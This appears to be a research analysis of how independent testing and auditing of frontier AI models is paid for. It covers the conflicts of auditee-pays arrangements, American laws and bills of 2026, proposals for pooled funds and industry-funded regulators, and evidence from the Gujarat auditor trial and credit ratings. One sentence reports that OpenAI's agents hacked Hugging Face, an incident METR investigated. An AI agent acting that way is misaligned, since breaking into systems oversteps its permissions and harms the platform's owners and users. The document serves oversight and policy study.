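# Levies and Pooled Funds to Pay for Independent Testing of Frontier AI

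## How frontier AI testing is paid for now and what a pooled fund would change

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American laws passed or proposed in 2026 identify them by the computation used to train a model (more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) and by the size of the company. Outside organisations called evaluators test these models and audit the companies' safety practices. Most of their funding for this comes from the developer under examination or from charitable donors. The proposal examined here would instead charge the whole industry by law, put the money in one fund, and have a regulator or other neutral body choose and pay the evaluators.

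### What an evaluator does

An evaluator may test a model directly by giving it tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into a computer network, recording how far it gets, and writing up what the result implies. Or it may audit the company by reading internal records and interviewing staff to find out whether the developer follows its published safety policy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the two in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, and they want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

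Both kinds of work have to be repeated because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluators therefore return or hope to return, and the problems with payment start with their hope of being asked back.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can walk away

Under the auditee-pays model, the assessed firm chooses its assessor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same assessor again. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers today either commission and pay for an evaluation or agree to take part in one. The developer controls the terms in both cases. Evaluators typically get access to non-public information through custom contracts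 that outsiders rarely see, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes.

Evaluators can depend on AI developers for more than fees. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

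An evaluator can have a financial incentive to soften its findings even if the developer never offers a bribe or makes an explicit threat. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the account for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the account from 10 to 40 per cent, writing it costs the evaluator about $1.5 million in expected profit (0.3 × $5 million). The evaluator would struggle to replace the client because there are so few frontier developers. It can avoid much of the expected loss without writing anything false, by agreeing to a narrower scope or describing a borderline result favourably.

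Credit rating agencies worked under the same arrangement, called issuer-pays, before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top AAA grade for a package of securities from one agency would take the package to another, and that securities backed by risky subprime mortgages ended up with top grades. AI developers can also shop around, and evaluators know this, although no AI evaluator yet sells a grade on which a whole market depends.

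The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers hire private verifiers, though it first sets out a real case for doing so. Legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies building them, rules fixed in advance become outdated, and private verifiers who are closer to the technology can compete to write better standards. But a verifier hired by a developer can win business by being easier to satisfy, as well as by being quicker or more competent. The institute proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a risk.

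### The American rules in December 2026

In 2026, American governments began to encourage and license outside audits of frontier developers, and one state began to require them. So far, these governments have let developers choose their own auditors.

| Arrangement | Standing in December 2026 | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, in effect since 29 September | Each company | Each company |
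| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; no duty to hire anyone | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The assessed party may pay |
| Connecticut pilot | Law; voluntary for developers | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | No stated rule |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee | The developer, from a licensed list if it is very large | The developer |

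The accord has the least legal force of the five. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Six companies signed: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

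Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The auditor checks whether the company has met the statute's safety duties, including following its own published safety framework, but the statute does not require the auditor to test models.

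The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the developer to pay the auditor but forbids tying the payment to the audit's results. It also bars the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. These clauses rule out crude forms of influence but leave the main one, because the developer hires an auditor each year and the audit provisions don't stop it from choosing a different one after an unwelcome report.

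From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to pay the state's emergency management agency a pro rata share of the cost of administering the Act. The money will cover the state's own expenses and none will go to auditors, so Illinois will have a levy on frontier developers but no fund for testing them.

The governor approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has the same entry, and the bill's author announced the signing in Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill failed this session, but it may have had an earlier version in mind, since it describes a bill that would have shielded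 certified developers from tort liability. The enacted text contains no such shield. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

California did enact a scheme for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private evaluators licensed or designated by a government. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but again the payment can't depend on the result.

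Connecticut's pilot resembles California's scheme but gives developers more reason to take part. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a developer that earns verification can offer it as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage. The rules for approving IVOs contain no payment terms, so whoever seeks verification presumably pays for it. A second statute, HB 5222, replaced these provisions with substantially similar ones, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026). The bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) lists HB 5222 as Public Act 26-100.

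The federal bill would give government the most control over evaluators. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The department could order further assessments to reproduce earlier findings. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. The risk of losing its licence would give an IVO a reason not to be lenient. But the bill would also give licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct, which would remove another reason to be careful.

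The bill repeats Illinois's yearly audit requirement for developers above a lower size threshold, with almost the same wording on payment. It would also have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry, so its drafters evidently saw the risk to independence. The bill would override state laws on auditing frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

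### Charge, pool, assign, pay

A pooled fund would replace the contract between developer and evaluator with four steps.

1. The law charges every firm in a defined group a levy, calculated on a base such as revenue or computation. A firm owes it whether or not it likes the evaluators.
2. The money goes into a pool held by a fund administrator, and no payer decides which evaluator receives it.
3. The administrator assigns each job to an evaluator from a list of qualified organisations.
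4. The administrator pays the evaluator under its own contract, whatever the evaluator finds.

Kalkar and colleagues would have a single administrator collect the money, select evaluators and pay them, while a separate body decides which evaluators qualify. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator. Developers would be charged because, in the paper's view, they create the risk, profit from the products and know more about the dangers than anyone else. One of the paper's models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors in the United States and is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and broker-dealers. It is a precedent only for charging and pooling, because listed companies still hire their own auditors.

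If a pooled fund paid the evaluator in the invented case, the developer could not respond to a harsh report by taking its business away. The fund's administrator would assign the next job, so the evaluator would not lose the $1.5 million unless the administrator also disliked harsh reports. The evaluator would still have a reason to please the administrator, so much depends on what the administrator rewards and who can pressure it.

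### Money, selection and access

Discussions of an evaluator's independence from a developer often fail to distinguish who pays the evaluator, who selects it, and who controls access to the model. These can be separate in practice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the firm pays in both cases, so a firm can fund its own review without choosing who conducts it.

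Moving the money to a separate account gives limited protection if the payments remain voluntary. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, and Meta could decline. Under a compulsory levy, developers could not refuse to pay, and if an administrator assigned the work, they could not choose their evaluators either.

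Neither change affects evaluators' access. The developer still holds the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who can explain them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and demanding very short turnarounds. A levy-funded evaluator could meet the same treatment, and its report would then cover only what the developer chose to show. If access depends on the developer's goodwill, an evaluator with guaranteed funding still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants access next time.

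In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been tensions over publishing the findings. Legal rights of access are firmer than promises but come with conditions. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but let developers restrict note-taking or require that the review take place on the developers' premises. The federal bill would limit an IVO's client to confidentiality terms "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and business information.

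Kalkar and colleagues propose more than either text provides. An evaluator would list the evidence it needs before testing begins, an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would issue binding decisions on disputes. A well-supported finding of insufficient evidence would count as a valid result, so that a developer could not get a better report by withholding material. A legislature could enact these rules with or without a levy. A fund could pay for computing credits of the kind METR used, but it could not get evaluators access to an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share.

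## Comparing the proposals made since 2023

The first proposals to pool money for testing frontier AI, made in 2023, were for voluntary schemes. A detailed design for a compulsory fund appeared only in November 2026. Between those dates, the idea that got furthest in Washington was an industry-funded regulator. Like a pooled fund, it would collect money from the AI industry, but it would spend the money on writing safety standards and, in some versions, on testing models with its own staff.

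### Voluntary pools, 2023 to 2025

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a consortium whose members would include AI developers and outside evaluators. They were more worried about coordination than money. They listed six publicly known outside evaluators as of September 2023, without claiming that the list was complete. They complained that the evaluators were too alike and not independent enough, that effort was misdirected and that knowledge did not circulate. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most and delegate them.

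Under the plan, the founders would first gather feedback, do more research and hold workshops, then write a final proposal, solicit funding and create the consortium. The plan relied on solicited funding rather than a levy, and the developers under evaluation would have belonged to the body that coordinated the evaluations.

The AI Safety Fund launched in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association the four companies founded that year. Contributions are voluntary. The fund gives grants for safety research, including research on better ways to evaluate models. That research is useful to evaluators, but the grants don't commission tests of particular models before their release.

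In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) wanted to build on the Safety Fund, using the German system of technical inspection as a model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie wanted AI companies to set up something similar before a disaster.

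Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would take contributions from the leading AI companies, perhaps in proportion to each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first money. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would then run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Safety Fund offered a precedent, since an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie thought an independent manager would also help with the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. They wanted a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliated.

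But the plan would not require any company to pay. Suppose five developers each gave $20 million a year and one left after a harsh assessment. The evaluator would keep its contract, but the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would know that the assessment was the reason. A voluntary pool therefore shifts the financial risk of a harsh assessment from the evaluator to the fund. This is still an improvement, because the fund could survive the loss of any one donor, though each loss would hurt because there are so few frontier developers.

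In an appendix published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reviewed alternatives to having the audited company pay. Insurers or business customers in high-stakes industries could pay the auditors, a regulator could run a pool, or an industry body or independent organisation could administer an industry-wide levy. They thought even a small levy might pay for a much larger auditing field, and that payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention. They endorsed none of these options, because there was little evidence on how well any of them worked, and called for research.

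### Industry-funded regulators, 2026

By the summer of 2026 most of the discussion in Washington was about self-regulatory organisations (SROs). An SRO is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

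Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would oversee it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google's main argument for a private body was that it could pay market salaries, hire people with security clearances and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency could.

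Under Google's plan, the industry's money would fund the FARO to set standards, but developers would still hire and pay their own auditors. At first, these auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own published safety framework, using predefined sets of documents. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report and sent it to the FARO in confidence. Tests against substantive safety standards would begin once those standards existed.

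In July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with a larger part in testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to carry out the tests. He expected industry to provide most of the money and said the body would need a lot of it to attract good people and pay for computing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis did not say whether industry's payments would also become compulsory.

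Thomas (2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*) suggested an AI regulator modelled on FINRA in April, before Google or Hassabis did, and in late July he filled in much of what they had left open. His SRO would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who buys it. He chose this over billing developers because the charge would reach foreign models and freely downloadable ones whenever they ran on American infrastructure, and because no single developer would supply enough of the budget to have leverage over the SRO. The companies charged and the developers would still overlap, since Google, for one, both develops frontier models and sells computing power. The SRO would propose its own budget and its government supervisor would approve it, within limits set by statute.

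Thomas proposed that the SRO's own employees do the testing and auditing, including of models that a developer uses only internally. One group of staff would design the tests and a separate enforcement group would examine the companies. He estimated that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn, and this is a large part of his case for a private body. He conceded that Congress could in principle give an ordinary regulator the same freedom over pay and funding, but he didn't think it ever would.

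Taxpayers might still pay for some testing under Thomas's plan. For foreign models that anyone can download, he wanted the American companies deploying them to pay for the testing, since the original developers have no reason to. But he also suggested that the supervisor keep a registry of approved models tested at public expense, so that deployers would not each have to repeat the work. He did not explain how the two ideas would work together.

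### A fund that hires and a body that tests

With a hypothetical budget of $100 million, a fund administrator could divide the money among several evaluators, hire a second one to repeat a disputed test, and stop using one whose work was poor. With the same budget, an SRO on Thomas's model could employ about 100 engineers at $1 million each, if it spent nothing on computing. Those engineers would gain experience with every developer's models, and it would be easier to clear one permanent staff for secret material than a changing list of contractors. However, a weakness in the SRO's methods would affect every developer's results, and there might be no second tester to notice it.

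The proposals also differ in how much say they give the companies that pay. Under Thomas's proposal, developers would elect some of the SRO's board members, though there would be more independent members. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no part in governing a fund. An SRO can therefore remove the commercial contract between a developer and its tester but still leave the developer some say over the tester's employer.

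According to Kalkar and colleagues, few people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI, and many of them already work for the developers as staff or contractors. An SRO would have to recruit from the same small group, but it could offer permanent jobs at industry salaries. A new fund would depend on organisations that already existed or could grow on its contracts.

### Splitting the money, or compelling it

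Two proposals from outside the AI companies dealt with payment more directly. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, responded in July to the sudden interest in FINRA. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three thought companies funding their own evaluators looked too much like the credit rating model that failed in 2008, though they did not object to an SRO as such.

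Their answer was to separate three jobs and the money for each.

- **Defining what counts as "safe" and "tested".** Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for this.
- **Building shared testing tools.** The AI companies would pay, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops benchmarks.
- **Evaluating models.** Institutions with a public-interest record would do this. Their example paired RAND, for its national security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its work on civil rights.

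The first two jobs have a stated source of money, but the third, which is probably the most expensive, does not. Nguyen and colleagues said that industry could fund and staff most of what was missing, and that it should commit the money for several years. They also wanted any agreement to tie the money to model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. This is a good idea that the other proposals lack, but an agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The plan also needs someone outside the industry to pay for the standards, and it names no one.

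In November, Kalkar and colleagues proposed the fullest version of a compulsory pooled fund. Legislation would require AI companies to pay in advance and would let the fund administrator enforce payment of unpaid bills. Fees would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many families of models a company has, how much they change and how complicated they are to assess. A sliding scale would keep smaller firms' fees in proportion, an idea borrowed from the International Accord, a factory-safety agreement in the garment industry. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

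The fund would also cover more than frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues criticise American legislation for concentrating on catastrophic risks and frontier companies, and they want evaluators to examine AI products in use. In one of their examples, a committee assigns a tutoring program built on a frontier model to an evaluator competent in both AI and education. The fund pays for the evaluation, and schools and parents get a version of the findings. As this market grows, businesses that adopt AI would contribute to the pool along with developers.

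A fund covering both tutoring programs and models capable of serious cyberattacks would have far more payers and claims on its money than one limited to frontier models. A legislature that wanted only frontier testing might prefer the smaller fund. The broader fund would also depend on institutions that mostly don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that new or existing bodies would have to administer the fund, designate evaluators, certify staff and validate methods.

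The table compares the AI Safety Fund with the six detailed proposals that followed it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator | Who approves the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | AI companies and philanthropists | No | The fund's managers, who award research grants | No public body |
| Koivula and Tlaie (July 2025) | AI companies, with philanthropists if willing | No | The fund | Nobody named |
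| Google (June 2026) | Industry | Membership is automatic; no payment rule given | Each developer hires its auditor | Nobody named |
| Hassabis (July 2026) | Mostly industry | Not stated | The standards body tests with federal agencies | Nobody named |
| Nguyen and colleagues (July 2026) | Industry for tools, others for standards | Multiyear agreements | No selector named; public-interest institutions evaluate | Nobody named |
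| Thomas (July 2026) | Computing providers | Yes | The SRO's own staff test | The government supervisor |
| Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) | AI companies | Yes | The fund administrator | A publicly accountable body |

Only two proposals, one by Thomas and one by Kalkar and colleagues, would clearly make payment compulsory, and only these two name a public body to approve the budget. The two features probably go together because a voluntary contributor who thinks a fund wasteful can stop giving, while a company that has to pay needs someone else to keep the budget in check. Of the two, only the plan by Kalkar and colleagues would use the money to hire outside evaluators, so it is the only scheme in the table with all the features of the proposal examined here.

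The proposals also tend to suit the people who made them. Google and the head of its AI laboratory favoured bodies that would give industry a formal role. Several people who proposed a consortium or a fund work in AI evaluation, a field that would receive the money. The 2023 consortium paper had a co-author from Apollo Research, an evaluator, and Kalkar and Chowdhury belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check which costs each proposal leaves out.

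### Charges already in legislation

American states have been more willing to charge developers for the government's own costs than to make them pay into a fund for evaluators. From January 2027, Illinois will bill large frontier developers for the cost of administering its safety law. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law amended in 2026, reportedly has a cost-recovery provision too.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and let it charge developers fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month. The fees would have paid for state administration, and the bill left developers to hire their own outside auditors.

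Kalkar and colleagues list eight US measures on independent verification as of October 2026, five enacted and three proposed. Besides the laws and the federal bill already described, the list includes a California register of AI auditors, a Virginia study of whether IVOs would be useful, an Ohio bill for voluntary licences and an earlier federal draft. Kalkar and colleagues do not mention a pooled fund for evaluators in any of the eight. But the cost-recovery charges give legislators a model for billing frontier developers, and an evaluation fund could collect its money the same way. It is harder to say whether a court would accept a much larger charge spent on private evaluators.

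### What became of the American plan

The White House began considering the SRO idea after a confused few weeks of government intervention in AI. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its newest models temporarily, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

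The plan broadly matched Hassabis's proposal, which the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised. It would have given AI companies and the Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks a larger role in setting safety standards. But officials had not settled what the regulator would test, what the SEC would do or, according to Claims Journal, how the plan would be funded.

Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, relayed Politico's account that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in mid-August. According to the same account, two options remained by early September, a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin saw a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after officials heard from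 industry. The timing fits that pattern but doesn't establish that the call changed anyone's mind.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the companies that make the most advanced models, but that the order had stalled. Even a signed order might not have produced a levy. Thomas thought the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and favour participants in government purchasing, but that making membership mandatory and the rules binding would take an act of Congress.

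Some critics thought the plan gave industry too much even in its stronger form. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026) argued from the history of finance that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Six days later the White House announced its accord with the AI companies, which was weaker than the SRO plan. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) noted that the accord carried no penalties. The accord also has no levy or pooled fund.

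### Britain's refusal to require testing

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also said that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that much of the race was between the United States and China (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

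A country could impose a levy to pay for testing without requiring developers to undergo it. But Reynolds's objection would also apply to a levy if developers disliked it enough to leave. His objection is stronger in Britain than it would be in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and where they could not give up the market so easily. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed with Reynolds, saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

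Drawing on a Guardian report, Constantin writes that British officials also feared a new regulator might cause the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, to lose its early access to American models. The institute runs on public money, so no developer can threaten its budget, but it still depends on developers for access to their models.

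## Judging whether a pooled fund removes bias or moves it

The case for a pooled fund depends on evaluators reporting more honestly once the firms they assess can no longer hire, pay or dismiss them. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators. The closest experiment involved environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Weaker evidence comes from credit rating agencies, some of which switched from charging investors to charging the companies they rate.

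### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limit an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, require audit teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports.

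Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards achieved little. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit at a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

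The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- **A central pool.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
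- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

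Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of both groups of auditors. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The table gives the share of particle readings just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), where an auditor would probably put an invented reading to avoid notice.

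| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned and paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

Assigned auditors still reported too many of these convenient readings, but far fewer than before. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29 per cent of readings, and the new system cut that rate by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories it had been assigned than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms volunteering for the new scheme.

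About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the fall depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, though other measurements at those factories suggest that the high readings were real.

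Honest reports changed a factory's behaviour when the factory had something to fear from them. The White House accord has no penalties, so more truthful audits might change much less under it.

### What the pool did by itself

The trial can't show what pooling alone achieved, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool pays but the factory still chooses, the factory can shop around for a lenient auditor. If an authority assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee is higher but there are no back-checks, the auditor can still take bribes.

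Some evidence exists on the separate parts, but it is weaker because it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the assigned factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories that still chose and paid them under the old system. If that second result holds up, a legislature could get some of the benefit without creating a fund, by adding back-checks to an auditee-pays scheme such as the one in Illinois.

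The money in the Gujarat trial came from funds raised for the study, and the factories contributed nothing. The trial therefore tested payment by an outsider and did not test whether companies that pay a levy can put pressure on the fund that receives it. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if such a system became permanent.

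### From chimneys to AI models

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the college staff could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet using the same procedure, and compare the result with a legal limit. Many AI evaluations have neither a standard procedure nor a legal limit. How far a model gets in a hacking test depends on how much computing power the evaluator uses, which tools the model has and how skilfully someone has written its instructions, so two honest evaluators can easily get different results.

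Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator may correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion. A back-check detects only careless or dishonest application. It could establish whether a developer kept the records its safety policy requires, or whether a particular model with particular tools broke into a particular test network, but not that a model which failed to break in is safe. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable measurements, and to phase in the second group as methods improve. Back-checks could follow the same timetable.

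Paying evaluators for accuracy is riskier to copy. Because testing methods are unsettled, "accurate" would in practice mean "in agreement with the back-checker". An evaluator that used a better method and found a danger the back-checker had missed could lose its bonus.

A fund would also have less data for judging evaluators than the researchers in Gujarat had for judging auditors, which included more than 13,000 audit readings. If a fund commissioned 30 evaluations a year from six evaluators and repeated a fifth of them, it would have six back-checks, or one per evaluator. The prospect of a back-check might deter an evaluator from inventing results, but one check a year is not enough to rank evaluators or set their pay. Frequent random reassignment would also take up evaluators' time, because they would have to keep learning new developers' systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments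 for financial auditors, who similarly need time to learn a client's books.

The 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat can't be used to predict the effect on AI testing. Auditors there were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything comparable. But the incentive is the same. Duflo and colleagues think this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. In 2013 they knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its auditor, though South Korea now assigns auditors to some companies. The trial shows that the same professionals can report quite differently when someone other than the audited firm chooses them, pays them and checks their work.

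### Changing who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings come closer to a test of payment alone, because the agencies changed whom they charged without anyone introducing assignment or back-checks. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose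 issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect from a conflict of interest.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switches and disputed the view that higher ratings were worse ones. It found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. The paper attributes this to the better access to private information that an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. If so, a pooled fund might make evaluators less lenient but also less well informed. A legislature would then need another way to get evaluators the information that developers now share willingly with those they choose themselves.

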